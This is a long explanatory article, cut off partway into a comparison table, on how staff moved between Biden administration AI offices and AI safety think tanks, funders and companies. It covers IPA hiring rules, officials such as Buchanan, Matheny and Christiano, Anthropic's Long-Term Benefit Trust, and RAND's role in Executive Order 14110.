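# Personnel ties between the Biden administration's AI offices and AI safety organisations

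## Which offices, organisations and hiring rules are involved?

Several of the people who wrote federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) under President Joe Biden (2021–2025) came from think tanks and research groups worried about severe harm from advanced AI. Others came from companies that build advanced AI, and some officials later took jobs at such companies. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for much of the think tanks' work on AI, and its main funder had also invested in the AI company Anthropic. Philanthropies concerned with AI risk also pay for fellowships that place technology staff with Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

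Critics on the right and the left object to these ties for different reasons. People who argue about the ties often treat three claims as one: that the ties exist, that they changed policy, and that they served one party or one company. Public records settle much of the first claim. The other two need a different kind of evidence, and judging that evidence requires some knowledge of what each office did, who paid the people who worked there and which rules applied to them.

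### The government offices

The National Security Council (NSC) advises the president on foreign and defence policy and coordinates the departments that carry it out. Under Biden, its technology staff worked on keeping China from getting advanced computer chips and on how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI, which Biden addressed in an October 2024 memorandum.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), also part of the White House, advises the president on science. In October 2022 it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles on harms such as discrimination by automated systems. People in Biden's AI offices did not all hold the same views on AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the blueprint, later told Politico's Brendan Bordelon that the focus on cataclysmic AI risk was "speculative science fiction"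 (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023).

Two more offices sat in the Commerce Department. One, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which sensitive goods companies may sell abroad and to whom. In October 2022 the bureau restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened those rules a year later, and in January 2025 it added a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, which the Trump administration withdrew that May.

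The AI Safety Institute was newer and had much less power. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 inside NIST, its standards agency, to test advanced models and write guidance on testing them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not license models or keep them off the market, whereas companies that break the export rules can be prosecuted. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

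### What the AI executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main directive on AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, according to a Senate Commerce Committee letter from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican (2024). Its strictest requirements applied to companies and were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training or planning to train a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government about the training, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of their safety tests. The term meant a general-purpose model capable enough to pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Until the Commerce Department set another threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than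 any publicly known model had then used, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Most of the order dealt with other matters. NIST had to write testing guidelines, and OSTP had to draw up rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Other parts covered the labelling of AI-generated content, civil rights, workers, visas for AI specialists and the appointment of a chief AI officer at each large agency. The order did not require anyone to get a licence to train a model. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

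In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days and had hired 150 people into AI roles. Cruz asked who had done the rest of the work, and suggested it was staff on loan from outside organisations, some of them funded by Open Philanthropy.

### The think tanks, the funder and the movement

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 to study technology and national security, with Jason Matheny as its founding director. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before it opened and another $42 million in 2021. Bordelon described the centre as almost entirely dependent on that donor. A CSET spokesperson replied that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers focused on present-day harms.

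RAND, a far older nonprofit research organisation, has advised the US military since the 1940s and runs several research centres under federal contract. Matheny became its chief executive in 2022, after working in the Biden White House. RAND also took money from Open Philanthropy and had some part in the AI executive order. Neither body fits neatly under the label "AI safety organisation", because both do a lot of work unrelated to AI catastrophe.

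The label "effective altruist" needs similar care because the movement has no membership list, and critics who apply the label to an official often rely only on a former employer or the source of a grant. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its followers give to causes such as global health and animal welfare, and many also rank an AI catastrophe among the gravest dangers. Bordelon counted key figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its adherents. Some of them signed a public statement in May 2023 warning of a risk of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022.

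Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is closely aligned with the movement. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supported the think tanks and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs one of the technology fellowships.

### Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's link to OpenAI began with a $30 million grant to the company in 2017. A spokesman, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that the money was for work on AI safety and bought no equity. Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, had also led a $50 million investment in 2016 in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded and ran. In October 2023, Adam D'Angelo still sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana.

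The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz personally invested in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board in October 2023, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been a roommate of her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive.

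Of these links, Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic matter most to the charge that somebody stood to profit from policy. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go back into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer removed the prospect of private gain, but the money available for giving still depended on Anthropic's success. Because Biden left office in January 2025, Moskovitz personally owned the shares for practically the whole period in dispute.

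### How an IPA assignment works

The staff loans Cruz had in mind are assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). The law lets a federal agency borrow someone from an outside employer for a limited time while that person keeps their job there. Of the several routes into government, this one attracts the most suspicion because the outside employer can keep paying the person's salary.

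The agency normally starts the process. Title 5 of the U.S. Code lets its head arrange an assignment if the outside employer agrees, the employee consents and the work will benefit both organisations. Eligible employers include state, local and tribal governments, universities and federally funded research centres. A nonprofit also qualifies if one of its principal functions is providing advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The definition does not include for-profit companies, so a frontier lab such as Google DeepMind cannot lend an employee to the White House this way. Lab employees need another route, such as an ordinary federal appointment.

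A nonprofit needs certification from a federal agency before it can send an employee to work in government. The agency reviews the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, bylaws, tax status and activities, and once it certifies the nonprofit, other agencies can rely on that decision. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the current regulation in the government's online code (eCFR), requires the person to have first worked for the outside employer in a career position for at least 90 days.

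The agency, the outside employer and the employee then sign a written agreement covering the job, its goals, the split of the costs and the conflict-of-interest rules. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, does not have to approve the agreement, according to its guidance to agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. An assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the home employer for at least 12 months before another assignment.

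Who pays an assignee depends on the form of the assignment. An assignee who takes a temporary federal appointment draws federal pay. One who comes "on detail" stays on the home employer's payroll, and under the U.S. Code the two organisations decide whether the agency reimburses all, some or none of that pay. OPM tells agencies that whichever organisation benefits more should generally pay the larger share.

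Cruz described the programme as a source of talent "at no cost" to agencies. That is true of some assignments, but not of most in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The audit covered 53 agreements at the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration. All four agencies used details, and most often they reimbursed all or most of the person's salary, benefits and travel. The Energy Department asked home employers to cover at least 15 percent. NASA had tried something similar in 2008 but dropped it two years later because most of the universities it dealt with had no money for it. The 53 agreements were not a random sample, and none came from the White House or the Commerce Department, so the audit cannot show what was typical for Biden's AI staff.

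Ben Buchanan, one member of that staff, ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity before moving to the White House on an IPA assignment. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university monthly, according to records that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. On that evidence, taxpayers paid for his White House work. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, but that is a looser tie than paying a White House official's salary.

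### Which ethics rules apply

For most ethics purposes, a detailee counts as a federal employee. An assignee commits a crime by taking part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their home employer's. Other laws forbid assignees to take outside pay for representing someone before the government or to disclose confidential information, and restrictions on contacting former colleagues continue after the assignment ends. Some assignees must also file financial disclosures, which are public for certain designated posts and confidential for others where the duties call for it. The four agencies in the audit told GAO that they screened assignees for financial conflicts just as they screened permanent staff.

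Federal law also bars outside salaries for government work, including work done by detailees. Since the IPA lets a detailee's home employer keep paying them, the ban presumably applies to any additional payment, such as a top-up from a donor.

The conflict-of-interest rule has a gap that matters to the argument about Open Philanthropy. It covers the finances of the assignee's employer, so someone from Georgetown has to stay out of a decision on a federal grant to Georgetown, for example. As GAO describes the rule, it does not mention the employer's donors or companies in which those donors own shares. A CSET employee with no stake in Anthropic could therefore work on policy that affected Anthropic without breaking any rule. It is fair to ask whether the rule should be broader, but complying with the ethics rules does not show that an assignee had no connection to an interested party.

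Under OPM's current guidance, an assignee may lead a project and hand out work, but may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. OPM also tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent posts, because it does not want the programme to become a way to change careers.

### What the government records

Each agency must keep a copy of every agreement it signs, for as long as it thinks appropriate. Nobody in government holds a complete list. Agencies stopped sending their agreements to OPM in 1997. OPM's central database covers assignments made as appointments, but agencies do not have to report those made as details, the form that all four audited agencies used. The Energy Department told GAO that 53 people had come to it on assignment between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but the database listed only one of them.

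GAO recommended that OPM start collecting the missing data. OPM refused, arguing that the reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the programme. In its *GAO-IG Act Reporting for Budget Fiscal Year 2026*, OPM still disagreed with the recommendation and planned no action, although the regulation allows it to request any reports it wants. So there is no official count of the people who worked on AI under Biden through the IPA, and any total comes from individual cases that reporters, congressional staff or the organisations themselves have made public.

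### Does the Act cover fellows in Congress?

Bordelon wrote that the IPA lets nonprofits like Horizon pay the salaries of fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". That is right for federal agencies, provided the nonprofit and the fellow qualify, but it looks wrong for congressional offices. The Act covers assignments to a "federal agency", and the U.S. Code's definition lists the parts of the legislative branch that count, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. It does not list senators' offices, representatives' offices or congressional committees. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but the regulation in the eCFR, as it stood in June 2026, repeats the statutory list without additions.

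Congress has its own rules for fellows. The House generally forbids private support for official work, but the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for established mid-career programmes that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. The fellow may stay on a sponsor's payroll but should not have duties that benefit the sponsor. In the Senate, a fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*.

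The mistake matters because the two systems are not equally enforceable. An IPA assignee at the Pentagon who works on a matter that affects their home employer's finances risks prosecution under the conflict-of-interest statute. Some criminal laws also bind House fellows, including the ban on representing others before federal agencies. But the bar on work that benefits the sponsor is a House standard, and the House Ethics Committee concedes that House rules technically cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees. It advises offices to get fellows to agree to behave creditably, and warns members that they may have to answer for what a fellow does in their name.

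## Who joined the Biden administration's AI offices from think tanks, safety groups and AI companies?

Seven officials often come up in arguments about these ties. Four of them worked at Georgetown's CSET, a think tank funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, before they joined the Biden administration. Paul Christiano had founded a safety research group and had earlier worked at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins had worked at Google DeepMind. Critics often include Jeff Alstott, though he came from another part of the government.

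| Official | Earlier work | Posts under Biden | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET | Senior technology posts at the NSC and OSTP | March 2021 to June 2022 |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor and CSET project director | NSC director for technology and national security, then White House special adviser for AI | 2021 to January 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET senior fellow | NSC senior director, later coordinator, for technology and national security | From 2021 |
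| Saif Khan | CSET research fellow | NSC director for technology and national security, later Commerce Department adviser | From early in the term |
| Jeff Alstott | Programme manager at a federal research agency | Technology posts at the NSC and OSTP | Left by April 2023 |
| Tantum Collins | Five years at Google DeepMind | NSC staff | In post by February 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, earlier at OpenAI | Head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute | Appointed April 2024 |

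Official biographies list posts and former employers but rarely explain how the government hired someone. Released documents settle this in only one of the seven cases, that of Buchanan, who came on an IPA assignment.

### Three arrivals from CSET

Matheny had a long government record when he joined the White House. Before founding CSET, he ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) supplied for a House hearing. Congress put him on its National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018.

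Jason Matheny joined Biden's White House as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security, and OSTP's deputy director for national security, CSET announced. He held the three posts at the same time, which gave him senior roles in the two White House offices that worked most on AI. He left in June 2022 and became head of RAND the next month.

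It is unclear how he was hired. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the intelligence agencies, calls him a former "senior civil servant" in the administration. That description is slightly odd, because deputy assistants to the president are usually political appointees, but it suggests that he held a federal job and was not on loan from Georgetown.

Chhabra's background seems less tied to the AI safety world. He wrote speeches for the secretary of defense from 2013 to 2015, worked on President Obama's NSC staff until 2017 and then ran a project on international order at the Brookings Institution, according to Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*. He was at CSET from 2019 to 2021. He joined the Biden administration as the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and later became coordinator, a title Matheny had held. He has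 since joined Anthropic.

Tarun Chhabra worked at the NSC under Obama and returned under Biden, the next Democratic president, which is an ordinary Washington career path. ICAS's *Tarun Chhabra*, an entry in a personnel tracker kept by a think tank that studies US-China relations, mentions his close working relationships with many of Biden's senior foreign policy staff. Those relationships would explain his appointment at least as well as his two years at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy.

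Khan, the chip specialist, had studied the semiconductor supply chain at CSET and argued for tighter controls on the equipment China needs to make advanced chips. He then became a director for technology and national security at the NSC, and later advised the commerce secretary, whose department writes and enforces the export rules. Of all the moves from CSET, his shows the clearest connection between a person's published work there and later government policy. But a government planning chip controls would have wanted to hire someone with his expertise regardless of who had funded his research.

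### The Buchanan records

Documents reported on by the Washington Examiner in April 2026 show that Matheny used the IPA to recruit Buchanan from CSET and assigned him to help develop the administration's AI policy. Georgetown kept him on its payroll, at the government's expense.

Buchanan served throughout Biden's term, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. He began as an NSC director for technology and national security and ended as the White House special adviser for AI. The Washington Examiner did not report whether the loan lasted all four years, the most the IPA allows, or whether he moved to an ordinary appointment when he was promoted.

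The Washington Examiner bases its case against the arrangement on financial ties. CSET, which had employed both men, depended on Open Philanthropy for funding, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at about the time they entered the White House. Buchanan later helped restrict exports of top-end chips to China, and the news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of that effort. In 2025 Anthropic wrote to the new Trump administration urging it to keep export controls in place. The Examiner reported that some people saw a conflict of interest in all this. It also quoted a warning Senator Cruz gave in 2024, two years before the documents came out, that AI staff on loan might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Cruz's office did not answer the newspaper's request for comment.

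The documents show who asked for Buchanan and who paid him, but they are much weaker evidence that Anthropic or its investor got a policy they had asked for. The main chip restrictions date from October 2022, more than two years before Anthropic's letter, and CSET researchers, including Khan, had been arguing for controls on chip technology before Anthropic existed. The Trump administration withdrew the later worldwide licensing scheme, not the 2022 restrictions on China, although the Washington Examiner wrote that it had rescinded the rule restricting chip exports.

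Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He described the job as a leave from his professorship, and said that Congress had passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government. He pointed out that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

That answers the charge that somebody outside government was giving him orders, for which there is no evidence. It does not fully answer a milder complaint, which the Washington Examiner also reported. The newspaper accepted that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that ties to CSET did not mean its funders had dictated anyone's opinions. But a donor who funds a think tank gives the people there time to write, a reputation and colleagues who may later be hiring for the White House. Matheny's recruitment of Buchanan is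 a clear example, and it needed no instructions from the donor.

### Alstott and Collins

Alstott had earlier worked at IARPA, the research agency that Matheny once directed. He held technology posts at the NSC and OSTP, then followed Matheny to RAND by April 2023. Bordelon called him "a well-known effective altruist" in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. If that is right, his tie to the network when he joined the White House was personal, through the movement and Matheny. He did not come from an organisation that Open Philanthropy was funding.

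Collins differs in that his link was to a company. His LinkedIn page, cited in Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter of July 2024, listed five years at Google DeepMind. By February 2024 he was on the NSC staff and co-chaired the interagency group that updated the government's list of critical and emerging technologies. Cruz named him and Christiano as officials who had close ties to dominant AI companies and might now see confidential data from those companies' competitors.

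The letter's evidence for this was Collins's previous job. Google DeepMind could not have lent him to the White House under the IPA, and Cruz did not say that the company was still paying him. Moskovitz was also not known to have a stake in Google DeepMind. Collins's case therefore fits the general worry about a revolving door between industry and government, but it adds little evidence that one donor's network staffed the administration.

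### Christiano's appointment to the AI Safety Institute

Christiano had the strongest technical record of the seven and caused the most open dispute. At OpenAI he ran the language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what people intend. He did early work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and later became a standard part of building chatbots. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical safety research. He also started a project to test companies' models from outside, which became the separate nonprofit METR.

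In March 2024, before any government announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees were threatening to resign over his expected arrival. Staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. They also worried about his ties to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. One source alleged that the agency had rushed his hiring without telling staff, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly made the choice herself.

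The story relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". VentureBeat did not say whether either worked at NIST, or how many employees had threatened to leave. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not replied to its requests for comment when it published. This is enough evidence to believe that somebody close to NIST was unhappy, but it only weakly supports the "revolt" in the headline.

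Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, gave the outlet a more mixed view. He considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for work the AI executive order required, such as assessing whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He also thought a fast hire was worth celebrating, given the order's deadlines. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since their agency was known for careful measurement and now had to build tests for hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. Kaushik said he hoped Raimondo would reconsider if NIST's best scientists did leave.

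Raimondo went ahead and announced Christiano as head of AI safety on 16 April 2024 (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute*, 2024). His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that mattered to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. No NIST scientist is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment.

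His background put him in an awkward position. In August 2024 the institute signed its testing agreements with OpenAI, where he had worked, and with Anthropic, where until that spring he had held a seat on a body with power over the company's board. But few people without experience at a frontier lab or a group like METR had done the kind of testing the agreements called for.

### What was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust?

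Matheny and Christiano were two of the first five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to give people with no financial interest in the company a say in who runs it. Critics often cite their seats as proof of a tie to Anthropic.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against profit, but stockholders normally still choose the directors and can remove them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this legal permission would not be enough if directors answered only to investors. In 2023 it therefore created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave them all to the Trust. The shares have no economic value, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number was to grow with time and with the money the company raised, reaching a majority of the board within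 four years. The Trust also receives notice before actions that could significantly alter the company.

Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. They were Matheny, Christiano, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that houses effective altruist projects. The list can be read as evidence of a shared social world.

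The extent of the Trust's power is disputed. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that directors chosen by the Trust still owe duties to the stockholders. A large enough majority of voting shares can also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Israel said that Amazon and Google, the biggest outside investors at the time, held no voting shares, so they could not force such a change. The researcher Stein-Perlman (2024) objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had published neither the agreement nor the size of the majority required, and that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees whenever they liked.

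Anthropic introduced the trustees in September 2023, fifteen months after Matheny had left the White House. He stepped down that December to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company notice quoted on the page of Stein-Perlman's post. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the AI Safety Institute, and told TIME he had resigned before taking the government post. On these accounts, neither man was a trustee and a Biden official at the same time.

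Neither man is known to have helped choose an Anthropic director. The company announced the Trust's first choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, in late May 2024, after both had left, though the trustees may have started looking earlier. Trustees held no equity, so their seats gave the two men no share in Anthropic's profits. The overlap at RAND does need explaining, because Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the AI executive order in October 2023, and RAND had played some part in preparing it.

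The Trust has become more powerful since the few months when Matheny and Christiano were members. Anthropic said in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the company's board. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that by October 2026 Shah was the only one of the first five members still serving, alongside the think tank head Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs.

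### How much of the team did the network supply?

Most of the senior officials working on AI had other backgrounds. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who oversaw much of the work on AI, had been a Democratic policy aide since the Clinton years. Arati Prabhakar, who became director of OSTP in October 2022, is an applied physicist who had previously led NIST and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

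Alondra Nelson, a sociologist from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, ran OSTP for much of 2022 and led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Her colleague Suresh Venkatasubramanian came from university computer science, and his "science fiction" remark suggests he was dismissive of warnings of catastrophe. Much of their office's work dealt with discrimination, privacy and other harms people were already suffering. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that one donor's concerns had taken over the whole administration.

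The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named seven leaders of the AI Safety Institute, and Christiano was the only one whose listed career included a frontier lab or a research group devoted to AI safety. Kelly, the director, had been a White House economic policy aide, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a long-serving NIST scientist. The chief of staff, Mara Quintero Campbell, had helped run another Commerce Department agency, and Mark Latonero had worked on AI policy at OSTP. Adam Russell had managed research programmes for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, joined to make sure the institute heard from civil society.

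No official list of Biden's AI staff exists to compare the seven against. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, looked into the later careers of 35 former Biden staffers whose work had involved AI policy. Seven would be a fifth of a group that size, but this is only a rough guide, because the publication drew up its own list and other officials may have had ties that no reporter has looked for. Bordelon also found current and former fellows of the Horizon Institute, the fellowship programme Open Philanthropy funded, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

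An average across the administration doesn't show that six of the seven worked at the NSC at some point. Two former CSET staff, Matheny and Chhabra, held its post of coordinator for technology and national security. Few offices were better placed to influence chip exports or the military's use of AI. People from CSET held several of the most important jobs in national security technology, though the claim that the network ran Biden's AI policy is too broad.

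### How does this compare with Eric Schmidt's funding of the science office?

Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, attracted this kind of complaint before Open Philanthropy did. In March 2022 Politico's Alex Thompson reported on its relationship with OSTP. According to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022), which summarised the reporting for the privacy group EPIC, Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff, later OSTP's chief of staff, while he was working at the office. Other staff had similar arrangements. OSTP's own lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Two more officials kept working part-time at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board Schmidt chaired. In December 2022 Thompson reported that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of jobs across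 the administration.

Schmidt's philanthropy paid the salaries of people while they worked in the White House, a closer financial tie than Buchanan's, whose salary was paid by taxpayers. Schmidt also had more varied business interests in AI than Moskovitz, whose known stake was in Anthropic. According to Winters, Schmidt had invested in Rebellion Defense, which sold AI to the military, and in the AI companies Sandbox AQ and Abacus.AI. He had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny served and which had recommended large increases in federal spending on AI.

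Venkatasubramanian, who had worked at OSTP, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" by paying to place people around Washington. The resemblance to Schmidt's funding is real, but critics disagreed about how his money had affected policy. Winters thought influence like his had helped to produce a federal policy that put AI development ahead of people's rights. Cruz, in his Senate Commerce Committee letter, linked the same Schmidt-funded staff to an "aggressive agenda" against algorithmic discrimination, which he regarded as a pretext for policing AI. Both men drew on Thompson's reporting about who paid whom, which was not evidence of which way the money had moved policy.

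## How much did RAND shape Biden's 2023 AI executive order?

RAND's part in the AI executive order is the strongest evidence that critics of these ties have. RAND acknowledges that its researchers helped with the order, and one of them, Jeff Alstott, had recommended some of its measures to the Senate six weeks before Biden signed it. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy was giving RAND millions of dollars to spend as RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. The order's safety and security measures resemble what Alstott proposed, though less than Senator Cruz has claimed. Some of the shared ideas were in government documents before Alstott or Matheny joined RAND.

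### From the White House to the signing

Matheny became head of RAND in July 2022, a month after he left the White House, and Alstott followed him there. About a year after Matheny's arrival, RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. One donor could not easily take control of an organisation of that size.

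By spring 2023 both men were pressing Congress to act on AI. In written testimony to a Senate committee that March, Matheny (2023) warned about large-scale disinformation attacks and the design of advanced biological weapons. In April Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million. Matheny put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), a grant record from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

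Alstott was already circulating a plan to require companies to get a licence before building advanced AI. On 19 April he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, as Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He described the plan as "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott had wanted it kept private because it was unfinished. That is a reasonable explanation for a draft, but keeping the plan private also meant that congressional staff could read it six months before the public heard of it.

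Matheny argued openly for licensing, before the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Alstott testified to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on 19 September, alongside Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, and one other witness, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023). Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

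In late October, Matheny told a RAND staff meeting that the organisation's analyses had informed an upcoming executive order, according to a later Politico report. Biden signed the order a few days after the meeting.

### How much money was involved?

Politico put Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND at more than $15 million, counting the April gift and $10 million for biosecurity in May. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists another $10.5 million in October, again for Matheny to allocate, which brings the year's total to about $26 million. Elsewhere, Open Philanthropy lists a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND. If that is the May gift, the total was $30 million. Even that would be less than 9 percent of one year's revenue at RAND, which may have spread the money over several years.

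The dates also limit what the money could have paid for. Alstott had shown his licensing plan to dozens of congressional staff by 19 April, so a gift made that month probably did not pay for writing it. The October gift came in the month Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for much of the work on it. The April and May gifts could have supported that work over the summer, though Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the gifts do not mention it.

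Open Philanthropy also praised Matheny's earlier record when it explained the April gift, which suggests it was backing someone whose judgement it already trusted.

### What did Politico find, and how did RAND reply?

Bordelon reported in December 2023 that senior RAND staff had helped shape the order. Cruz cited his article in a 13 September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). In Cruz's summary, Alstott and other RAND personnel gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which covers safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller contribution, saying RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

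Bordelon obtained audio of a meeting at which some RAND employees raised concerns about the organisation's work on AI. According to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), an interview with Bordelon for Politico's newsletter, they feared that RAND, having taken Open Philanthropy's money, had become a vehicle for getting effective altruist ideas into policy. The audio is good evidence of dissent inside RAND but not evidence about who wrote the order, since the employees may have known no more about that than outsiders did.

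Bordelon did not think it especially unusual for former White House officials to move to a think tank and keep advising the government. He worried more about their links to a movement with close ties to leading AI companies, and about the size of that movement's funding. He told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its funding beyond a subject area, but that its spending made policy experts reluctant to publicly criticise the focus on catastrophe. RAND said the funding did not affect the substance of its recommendations. Both accounts could be right, since a donor can enlarge a field of research without changing any one report.

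Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre working on biological threats and emerging technology, complained in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that the Politico article had a "conspiratorial tone". He said RAND had supplied policymakers with research for decades, and added, "It is literally what we do." He said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or known about it, though he thought their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it unrelated to security. But he could speak only for his own centre, and Politico's report was mainly about Alstott.

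In September 2025, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News for *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" because policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with what Matheny told his staff in 2023, because a chief executive can report on his organisation's work without having done it. It also does not contradict Politico's account of Alstott, and "technical expertise" is vague enough to include written drafts.

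### Did the order contain all six of Alstott's recommendations?

Cruz wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. His footnote cites the testimony and the order as a whole but does not match any recommendation to a clause. The table compares the recommendations in the testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), with section 4 of the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

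| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Required reports on large clusters and proposed checks on foreign cloud customers | Close, mainly on reporting |
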